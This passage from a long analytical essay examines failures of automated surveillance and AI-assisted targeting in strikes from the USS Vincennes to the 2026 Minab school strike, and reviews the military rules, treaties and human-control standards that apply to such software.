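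Someone also has to decide which alerts were wrong. If Africa Command did this for Somalia and counted only the civilian deaths it had confirmed, it would find almost no errors. An independent investigator would find more, and comparing the rejection figures with that higher count would give a quite different result.

Some of this can reasonably be kept secret, because an enemy who knew which vehicles the software tends to miss would use them. Totals for a whole campaign, released a year late, would reveal much less, and auditors with security clearance could see the rest. Officials have been willing to publish numbers that make the system look good. When the Pentagon refused to discuss changes in Maven's management, citing operational security (OPSEC), a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that "if you're that worried about OPSEC, you wouldn't be showing these videos".

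In 2025, Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Anyone repeating the Airwars comparison with the current version of Maven would have more strikes to study than in any earlier year, but no official death count to compare with the local reports.

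## Strikes and failures that involved automated surveillance

Armed forces rarely publish how often their systems or operators are wrong, but a disaster can lead to an official inquiry, leaks and interviews with survivors. Five such cases between 1988 and 2026 help show where the process from sensor to decision fails. Not all of them involved AI, but in each one people relied on a machine to watch something for them, then acted on its output or decided not to.

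### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its radar picked up an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced combat system, which tracks aircraft automatically. Aegis tracked this one correctly, and its tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and broadcasting a civilian transponder code.

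The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter. One sailor had read a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to the range of the airfield and picked up another aircraft on the ground. Another looked for the flight in a commercial timetable and missed it. Crew members then told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, and the captain acknowledged the remark. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

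The ship's missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The Pentagon's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked properly and that stress and a fixation on the expected attack may have led the crew to distort the data without realising it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

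That verdict somewhat understates the equipment's faults. The system had the correct altitude data, but the large screens did not show it, so in the middle of a gunfight a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's inquiry considered the captain's decision to fire reasonable given what his crew had told him. Critics replied that he had taken the ship into Iranian waters, and that the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft and judged it harmless. Iran has maintained that the Americans knew what they were shooting at.

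### Barisha, 2019

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, Project Maven's detection software found a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed.

The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and that the others were driving him home. The US military has not published how long the commander had to decide, what images he saw, or whether anyone pointed a second sensor at the vehicle before the attack.

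The military rejected Barakat's claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book, which seems to be the only source for it.

If Maven's task was to find vehicles, it did so correctly. There is no indication in the published account that the software labelled this one hostile, and an object detector normally cannot determine that. Somebody drew that conclusion, perhaps from the vehicle's position and direction. The military has not shown any evidence that the three men were fighters. If they were labourers, the alert was a false alarm for the commander's purposes, even though the label "vehicle" was accurate.

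Without Maven, the men might have driven past unnoticed. But on another night the same alert could have saved the raiding party from a car bomb, so the incident doesn't show that the software should have ignored the vehicle. The alert gave the commander another judgement to make when few sensors were free to help.

### The Gaza border, 2023

Israel completed a new barrier around the Gaza Strip in 2021, with radar, cameras, underground sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Observers, most of them young female conscripts, watched the camera feeds from nearby bases.

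Surviving observers told Israeli journalists that for months before the attack of 7 October 2023, they had watched Hamas fighters on camera training, digging and studying the fence, and that officers had dismissed their reports. Israeli intelligence also had a copy of a Hamas plan for a mass assault. According to a November 2023 investigation by The New York Times, an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

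The army therefore had months to check these reports, but only hours to check the last sign, which came the night before the attack, when dozens of phones in Gaza began using Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed the signs before dawn and decided against a general alert. Hamas began firing rockets at about half past six. Its drones and snipers disabled cameras, communications masts and remotely operated guns, and observers lost much of their view. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

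The Israeli military published the main findings of its own inquiries in February 2025. It concluded that it had believed Hamas was deterred, and had relied too heavily on the barrier and on early warning from intelligence. Israelis still disagree about how much responsibility generals and politicians each bear, and how far up the warnings went.

It is also hard for outsiders to establish how unusual the warnings were. Hamas trained often, and its members had activated Israeli SIM cards before without attacking. An officer who has heard many such warnings and seen no attack will discount the next one, much as an operator does after a hundred false alerts. That makes the decision easier to understand, but it is still difficult to defend, because missing an attack meant enormous harm, while a false alarm could have meant only a lost night's sleep for some extra soldiers at the fence.

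### Lavender, 2023 to 2024

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about software called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets at one stage.

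One officer said he spent "20 seconds for each target" and "had zero added-value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. According to +972, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. Officers had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 10% of them wrong.

If that error rate held for all 37,000, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Checking that a target was male would remove only the women among them. The officers said the next step was often an air strike on the person's home. Alerts that are right 90% of the time would be excellent for a navy choosing where to send a patrol boat, because the crew can look before anyone acts.

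The list was not so long that the reviews had to be short. At 20 seconds per entry, reviewing the whole list would take one person 206 hours, or about five weeks of work. At ten minutes per entry, it would take 50 people about three weeks. An army at war might well be unwilling to spare that many people, and ten minutes might not be enough to find every mistake.

The officers said that strikes on people Lavender had flagged also killed many of those people's relatives and neighbours. There is no reliable death toll because no one has published a list of the strikes that began with a Lavender flag. No inquiry with access to the review logs has published its findings.

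The Israeli army rejected this description. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Parts of both accounts could be true, because software that combines intelligence sources into a score could be described as a database or as a predictive tool, and officers can spend 20 seconds on a check that the rules say should be thorough. Until someone releases the logs showing how long each review took, the 20-second figure relies on anonymous testimony and the claim of independent examination relies on the army's own statement.

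### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target in data it passed to Central Command.

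The label was years out of date. Satellite images show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The school also gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and pink and blue walls. According to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, anyone could have found the school online.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit agency criticised its shortcomings in 2020. A US official gave a similar account in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet,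 AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), saying that the people who developed targets did not know that the building was a school.

#### The checks before the strike

People had looked at this target several times. Senator Tim Kaine asked the defence secretary in a letter why the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst's warning (Kaine, 2026). The Decoder reports that the images in use were seven years old. Their age can't be the whole explanation, because an image from 2019 would have shown a fence that was already at least about three years old. Either the reviewers did not look closely, or they saw in a walled building beside a naval base what the label had led them to expect.

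*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers who said that reviewers would normally have examined the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. American procedure also includes an optional step, target vetting, that tests the intelligence behind a target. It is not publicly known whether Central Command used it. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

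In July, CNN reported that the software used to develop targets had displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as repeated alerts inside the platform. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, writes that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

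Obeying the warnings seems to have been feasible for a government that chose the date of the attack. If each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets had needed a two-hour check, the work would have taken about 2,000 hours, or one week for 50 analysts. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency and its sister agency for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. Those analysts had other duties, however, and the two-hour figure is a guess.

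#### The deaths and the inquiries

Teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. The first missile hit at about 11:20, and by one teacher's account the second hit less than a minute later. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. State media had reported 168 deaths before an Iranian prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April.

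The military's preliminary inquiry found within two weeks that the United States was responsible and that officers had built the target coordinates from outdated data. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error. An officer from outside Central Command then carried out a fuller investigation and submitted it in April. Central Command kept it and, according to Cohen's sources, never ordered the detailed damage review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. O'Connor reports that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was responsible and doubts that any report can be conclusive.

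#### Software, old data or human checking

Reporters first suspected AI, partly because of its large role elsewhere in the campaign. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and the Arms Control Association says that Maven helped identify the most important ones. Neither publication says that Maven or Claude selected the school. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources say that the compound would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

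There is strong evidence that the data was old, from several news organisations with sources in different parts of the government. The evidence that people failed to check it is nearly as strong. The claim that commanders knowingly bypassed warnings rests on three anonymous sources cited by CNN, and Central Command has neither confirmed nor explained it. O'Connor's November summary of media reports still lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, but does not explain how it contributed.

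AI could have contributed by speeding up targeting. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day needs that many ready, which might explain the rush. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each one. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The Guards' navy was a high priority, so even a much shorter list might have included the base in Minab, with the same wrong label on the building next door.

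Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can. AI probably could have found the school, but somebody had already found it in 2019 and nobody read their note. A better detector connected to the same tool would have produced another note that went unread. There were also fewer people whose job was to object. The Associated Press reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the office that was updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, and that staff knew the lists were out of date.

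### Four causes

| Case | What the system or record showed | Time to check | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Under four minutes | Crew misread correct data |
| Barisha | A vehicle | Unpublished | Somebody treated it as a threat, apparently wrongly |
| Gaza border | Preparations for an attack | Months, then hours | Officers discounted the warnings |
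| Lavender | A person scored as a likely fighter | Reportedly 20 seconds | Reportedly, wrong detections that reviewers barely checked |
| Minab | A military building | Years, then a day or two | Stale data, and reportedly ignored warnings |

Only Lavender looks like a case of false detection, and the Israeli army disputes the officers' account of it. A more accurate detector would have made no difference on the Vincennes, where the radar was already correct, and probably none at the Gaza border. Barisha is harder to classify because the software correctly identified a vehicle, and the mistake, if the survivor is right, was to treat that vehicle as an enemy.

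Stale data is an old problem. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times notes that the military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. In Minab, too, the people at each stage seem to have assumed that someone at an earlier stage had checked the target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing procedures could make such errors faster.

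### Whether another approval would have helped

After strikes like these, people usually propose adding a human approval step. How much this helps depends on what the extra reviewer can see. If each reviewer misses one error in five and the two work independently, both will miss only one error in 25. But if both read the same out-of-date record, the second will catch nothing that the first missed.

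On the Vincennes, the captain was the approval step. A second captain who heard the same spoken reports would probably have fired too. Someone who ignored the reports and read the altitude off the display could have caught the mistake in seconds, and the judgement aboard the Sides suggests that a fresh reading of the data could lead to a different conclusion. But that person would have struggled to be heard in under four minutes, since one officer had already mentioned an airliner without preventing the launch.

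In Minab, several revalidations had already failed, and another signature on the target list would only have added one more. A reviewer with a new satellite image, or just a search engine, would very probably have found the school. An automatic comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts proposed to the Los Angeles Times, would very probably have found it too. Such a comparison would raise false alarms, because maps have mistakes and bases have clinics and nurseries, but people could check the alarms before a war. A rule against striking targets whose data had expired would have been a stronger safeguard still, provided that a commander in a hurry could not waive it.

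If the officers' account is accurate, the Lavender reviewers were an approval step in name only. A second reviewer with the same 20 seconds would just have checked again that the target was a man. More time and access to the underlying intelligence would have caught some of the errors, though there is no way to estimate how many. In Barisha, a second person might have asked why the vehicle was a threat and requested another camera, but it is unknown whether there was time.

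The proposed approval step would not have helped at the Gaza border, because it can only block an action, and nobody there had asked permission to do something dangerous. Another layer of officers between the observers and the generals might have filtered out even more warnings. The observers needed a way around the officer who had dismissed them, or the authority to raise the alert level themselves for a night.

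Another approval would therefore help most with misread data and false detections, provided the approver has the original evidence and time to use it. It would do little about stale data unless the approver looks outside the record, and nothing about a warning that leaders have decided not to act on. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point to a congressional human rights commission in September 2026: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Skitka's simulator experiments also give reason for caution, because adding a second crew member brought no significant improvement.

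### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Each of the five cases is included because many people died or because the allegations were shocking. The cases help identify ways oversight can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because nobody has counted the times when crews read their displays correctly under fire or reviewers took a school off a target list in time.

The selection also distorts which causes appear. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors. When people catch a false detection, there is usually no disaster to investigate, so false detections may be rare among these cases partly because human checking works fairly well against them.

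Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer than they were. The real number of alerts is unknown, but suppose, as an invented example, that 400 of the first day's targets in Iran carried an accurate alert about old data, and that one of those targets was a school. A commander who ignored the alerts would have found the expected military target 399 times. Ignoring them would still have been reckless, but the alert on the school would have stood out far less in a list of 400 than it does after the strike.

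AI's role in these incidents is particularly easy to misjudge. Critics blamed it in Minab within days, on little evidence. No one outside the government learned that AI had played a role in Barisha until seven years later. When Airwars asked about the civilian killed in the February 2024 strikes, Central Command first said there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting, then said it couldn't tell.

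Reports of near misses would correct some of this. Airlines routinely collect them so that investigators can learn from mistakes that killed nobody. An armed force could do the same with alerts that a reviewer rejected at the last minute and targets that turned out to be out of date. But according to Cohen's sources, Central Command has so far restricted the interviews from the Minab investigation to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used them to avoid the same mistake.

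## Which rules apply to surveillance software

Most of the detailed rules on military AI are about weapons, so they often don't cover software that only finds targets for others to attack. Some governments have also adopted general principles for all military AI, which cover this software but are less demanding. The law of war applies to the people who plan and order an attack, however they found the target.

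### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force, but this does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

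Nobody has formally defined "appropriate" either. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and where it operates. This is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a planner choosing a building to strike has days. But the vagueness also makes it hard to prove that anyone has broken the rule.

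Most surveillance products fall outside the directive because it does not apply to "unarmed platforms", such as a glider with a microphone, or to systems "that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators", as long as an operator still chooses what to attack. Detection software is therefore covered when it is part of a weapon system, but not when an armed force buys it separately.

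The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with "all related equipment" needed for self-sufficiency. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is related equipment. The argument is weak for a cruise missile, which will fly to any coordinates it receives, and stronger for a gun that can't find its target without the software.

The exclusion matters because covered systems must meet some useful requirements. They need realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat them, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Officials must also watch for changes to the system or its surroundings that call for new tests. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the directive's strictest check, in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

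CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover software that directs weapons, because software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets performs the function of selecting and engaging targets as much as a drone does. Its proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", which would still leave out software that only makes recommendations. But the paper also expects the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a glider's classifier. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the present definitions put AI that proposes courses of action to a commander.

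### Newer American policy and pending law

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and, according to Oliverio, for redesigning military work around what AI can now do. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under such a policy, suppliers could no longer use contracts to keep their surveillance software out of targeting, so the limits would have to come from the law and the Pentagon's own policy.

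The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, covers AI in all national security work and therefore includes surveillance software. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". They must also ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify a system that American forces depend on. This could stop a supplier from quietly changing a detection threshold, if officials count that as a material change. The memorandum sets no minimum detection rate and no minimum time for checking an alert.

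It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. On 16 September, Oliverio still cited the 2023 text as the Pentagon's rule.

Congress may add its own requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require systems to allow human supervision and intervention, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of "target selection data and logic". It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which would help with the shortage of information about errors that people catch in time. The Arms Control Association notes that the testing office responsible for checking these systems faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

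The research group LawAI lists autonomous weapons policy among the subjects of the House and Senate drafts, which negotiators still had to reconcile. The provisions cover autonomous weapons and military AI, but their effect on a product that only detects would depend on how the final text defines a covered system.

The Pentagon's general principles for AI cover surveillance software. Under the 2020 version, Pentagon personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" with any AI, armed or not. A 2021 memo added six tenets for responsible AI, including monitoring of systems in use. In October 2026, Congress's audit agency published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI project, including target recognition and the processing of surveillance data. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that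 four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the teams had at least begun to apply the tenets. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. Officials are therefore expected to follow principles for surveillance software, but there is no directive for it like the one for weapons.

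Witnesses discussed this gap on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body. Anna Mysyshyn, the Ukrainian researcher who warned the commission about relying on an approval button, also doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. According to Oliverio, Chapa wanted policymakers to consider whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Those questions apply to a sonar classifier as well as an armed drone, so a rule based on them would not need the exclusions in Directive 3000.09.

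### British, NATO and European rules

Joint Service Publication 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, including software that only detects. It implements five principles from 2022, one of which is that "human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established". A separate British commitment to "context-appropriate human involvement" is narrower, because it concerns weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

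For a service such as Atlantic Net, someone in the ministry would therefore have to be responsible for the software, but the commitment on weapons would not apply. The ministry's internal policy also does not bind a company's employees directly, so the ministry has to write the relevant parts into the contract. The full terms of the Atlantic Net contract are secret.

NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, also cover AI applications in general. Allies agreed to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) called the strategy containing these principles the strongest international commitment to responsible military AI at that time. The principles apply to NATO's version of Maven, but they don't specify how many alerts one person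 may handle or how accurate those alerts must be.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells the same ship-detecting camera to a navy and to yacht owners must comply with the Act when it sells to yacht owners, although the heavier obligations apply only to uses the Act classes as high-risk. For those uses, the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. Navy operators would benefit from the same requirements, but EU governments kept military systems out of the Act partly because defence remains a national responsibility.

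### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, binds Britain and most other countries. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions.

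The duty to verify a target applies whether the first sign of it came from a scout, a radar or a trained model. This duty falls on people, and software can't perform it for them or relieve them of it. An alert can still help them verify the target, for example when a radar detection supports what a drone's camera shows.

Britain has said it understands "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. A crew under fire may have no time to point a second sensor at a contact. Planners who prepare a target list over several weeks usually do, so a 20-second check is much harder for them to defend. The treaty sets no minimum precision for an alert. If 9% of a system's alerts are real, an alert is plainly no more than a reason to look. If 90% are real, a commander could be tempted to treat an alert as proof, even though one in ten would be wrong.

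A commander therefore needs to know the system's precision to judge how much more checking an alert requires. If the supplier keeps that figure secret, or nobody has measured it in local conditions, the commander lacks the information to carry out their legal duty well.

The protocol's rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. At sea, the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, a somewhat looser duty. These rules do not apply outside an armed conflict.

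### Whether decision support needs a weapons review

Under Article 36 of the same protocol, a country that develops or buys "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not define those words, and lawyers disagree about whether they include decision-support software.

Those who favour a review argue that "means or method" must cover more than weapons, because the words would otherwise be redundant. A new way of choosing targets could then be a new method even if the bombs are old. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, a legal review of the bombs would not have revealed the errors in Lavender's list of names. A review also takes place before anyone uses the software, when the buyer can still refuse it or demand changes, whereas the duty to verify arises with each attack. A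 reviewer with thousands of test results might notice that a model confuses a particular kind of farm vehicle with a rocket launcher, which an operator can't see from one alert.

Opponents reply that software which only informs people does no damage, and that the commander must still obey the law in every attack. Armed forces don't generally put maps, radios and binoculars through a weapons review, although all of them affect who gets hit. If influencing an attack were enough to require a review, weather forecasts would need one too. Another objection is practical: suppliers may retrain a model every few weeks, and legal advisers could not review every version.

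The practical objection is the easiest to answer. Under Directive 3000.09, an updated autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what officials approved. A legal review of software could use a similar test. The objection about maps and forecasts is stronger, but it mostly shows that the review requirement must not cover everything that informs a commander.

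The disagreement is over whether a "method of warfare" is only what causes the damage or also the process that determines where the damage falls. The second view supports a strong case for reviewing software that nominates particular targets, but a weak one for reviewing software that watches a stretch of sea for many purposes. Wood and colleagues draw a similar distinction, finding target nomination more fraught than intelligence processing. A government could review such software without conceding that the treaty requires it.

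### Meaningful human control

Supporters of stricter rules often want armed forces to keep "meaningful human control", a standard that applies whether or not a product counts as a weapon. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision. By 2014 the term was central to UN discussions of autonomous weapons. According to Devitt's summary, the ICRC wants effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

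Liu and Xu describe an account of what makes control meaningful by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who started from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions. The process behind an action has to respond to reasons for and against it, and it has to be the person's own. An operator who approves every alert fails the first condition, because they would approve each one whatever the evidence showed.

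*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) turns the idea into conditions that these teams must meet. The chapter, by engineers at the Dutch research institute TNO, requires that people make every moral decision, meaning any that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. To do so, they need enough time and information, and an awareness of the situation. If a system hands over a decision without these, the person becomes a scapegoat for a bad design. The chapter explicitly includes software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, because people further down the chain may use force as a result.

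A machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made, as a guided torpedo does. In the TNO chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues describe a harder case, a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship. Whether the mine decides anything depends on how much freedom it has to interpret its instructions, which they leave to expert judgement. They also rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read literally, this rule would exclude almost every surveillance system, since leaving a small boat off the display can influence a decision to fire.

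Critics have this sort of difficulty in mind when they call the standard too vague. The United States has objected that it is subjective and ambiguous, and Liu and Xu acknowledge that it has no universally accepted definition and is not part of existing humanitarian law. Devitt also mentions doubt about whether "meaningful" adds anything to "control". The American objection is less persuasive because the United States' own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no clearer.

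The conditions can be made easier to test than the phrase itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose to analyse, design and evaluate control throughout a system's development. They give the people concerned a morally difficult task to find out which values are at stake, then design how people and machines share the work. They tried some of these methods with military users on a search-and-rescue task involving robots and soldiers. A buyer could also set figures for some of the conditions. In the earlier example with 303 alerts a day, one person has under five minutes for a check that takes ten, so the arrangement fails the condition on time. The information condition could require that the operator can hear the original sound.

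Undersea surveillance has the opposite problem from missile defence, because so little happens that nobody can pay attention throughout. Devitt suggests that commanders make some decisions before the mission, in an "advance control directive" modelled on the documents in which patients record their wishes in case they later can't decide. Staff would first watch a sped-up simulation of months of slow operations to see how the system behaves and judge whether its actions were lawful. During the mission, a log would leave out the uneventful hours and highlight changes and ambiguities.

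Devitt's proposal seems well suited to gliders because it makes the choice of what to report a command decision rather than a technical setting. Its weakness is that a commander has to imagine the situation in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that early decisions allow more time for thought but rest on less accurate information. The proposal also leaves the specific legal and ethical requirements for later work.

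### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2025, a group of government experts was still discussing a draft text, including its definitions, according to Just Security. The UN's New Agenda for Peace had called for a binding agreement by 2026, but in July of that year Just Security judged that its core goals had not been met, partly because countries disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

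The experts were due to report to a review conference of the convention in November 2026. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force at the end of 2026. Even a new protocol adopted at that conference would take effect only six months after 20 countries had accepted it. In September, *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) still described a "contested and incomplete normative framework".

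These talks largely exclude decision support, and therefore most surveillance software, because the draft text concerns systems that engage a target without human intervention. A separate UN discussion covers decision support but is less likely to lead to a treaty. In December 2024, the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the military domain and asked governments for their views, focusing on uses other than autonomous weapons. A year later, it called for informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva during 2026. These exchanges can help governments compare their policies, but they can't produce binding rules.

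### A submarine report and a list of vehicles

Which rules apply depends on how the software is used, as two hypothetical products show. One is a network of unarmed gliders that reports submarines to a naval commander. The other merges drone images and ranks vehicles in the order it recommends attacking them.

| Rule | Gliders that report a submarine | Software that ranks vehicles |
|---|---|---|
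| Directive 3000.09 | Excluded, unarmed | Covered only as part of a weapon system |
| British and NATO principles | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Excluded if solely military | Excluded if solely military |
| Duty to take precautions | Only if someone plans an attack in a conflict | Applies to whoever plans or decides on the attack |
| Weapons review | Probably not required | Disputed |
| Draft UN text on autonomous weapons | Excluded | Excluded while a person approves each attack |

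In peacetime, a foreign submarine in international waters is usually there lawfully. A naval commander can follow it but has no right to sink it, so a false alarm from the surveillance network mainly wastes a frigate's time. In wartime, the same false alarm could lead to a torpedo attack within minutes. The commander would then need to take reasonable precautions, including against mistaking a neutral vessel for an enemy, but the software and its error rates would be unchanged. A navy should therefore test the network for wartime use from the start, although the rules don't clearly require this in peacetime.

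If an American version of the gliders carried a torpedo, the exclusion for unarmed platforms would no longer apply, and the detection software would have to meet the directive's standards for testing and displays. If the gliders were unarmed, the directive would not cover their software, even though a crewed ship could fire based on the same alert.

The vehicle-ranking software is closer to the use of force, but its legal position depends partly on how the armed force installs it. The directive does not cover it as a separate intelligence program, but does cover it as a semi-autonomous function if it is built into a drone's weapon system and an operator selects the targets. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of each tank. Just Security gives the example of a formation that scatters in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives.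 If the swarm then searches for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the software is choosing among vehicles that the operator never saw separately, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers them.

Even when a person approves every vehicle, the ranking can mislead them. A truck might be at the top because the software rates it as very likely to be military, or because it would be a high-value target if it were. Only the likelihood score is relevant to the duty to verify, so the screen should show the two scores separately.

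## Who is accountable when a detection is wrong

The law of war makes the people who plan and order an attack responsible for verifying the target. Responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign when those people relied on a label that one company's software produced and another company's employee passed on.

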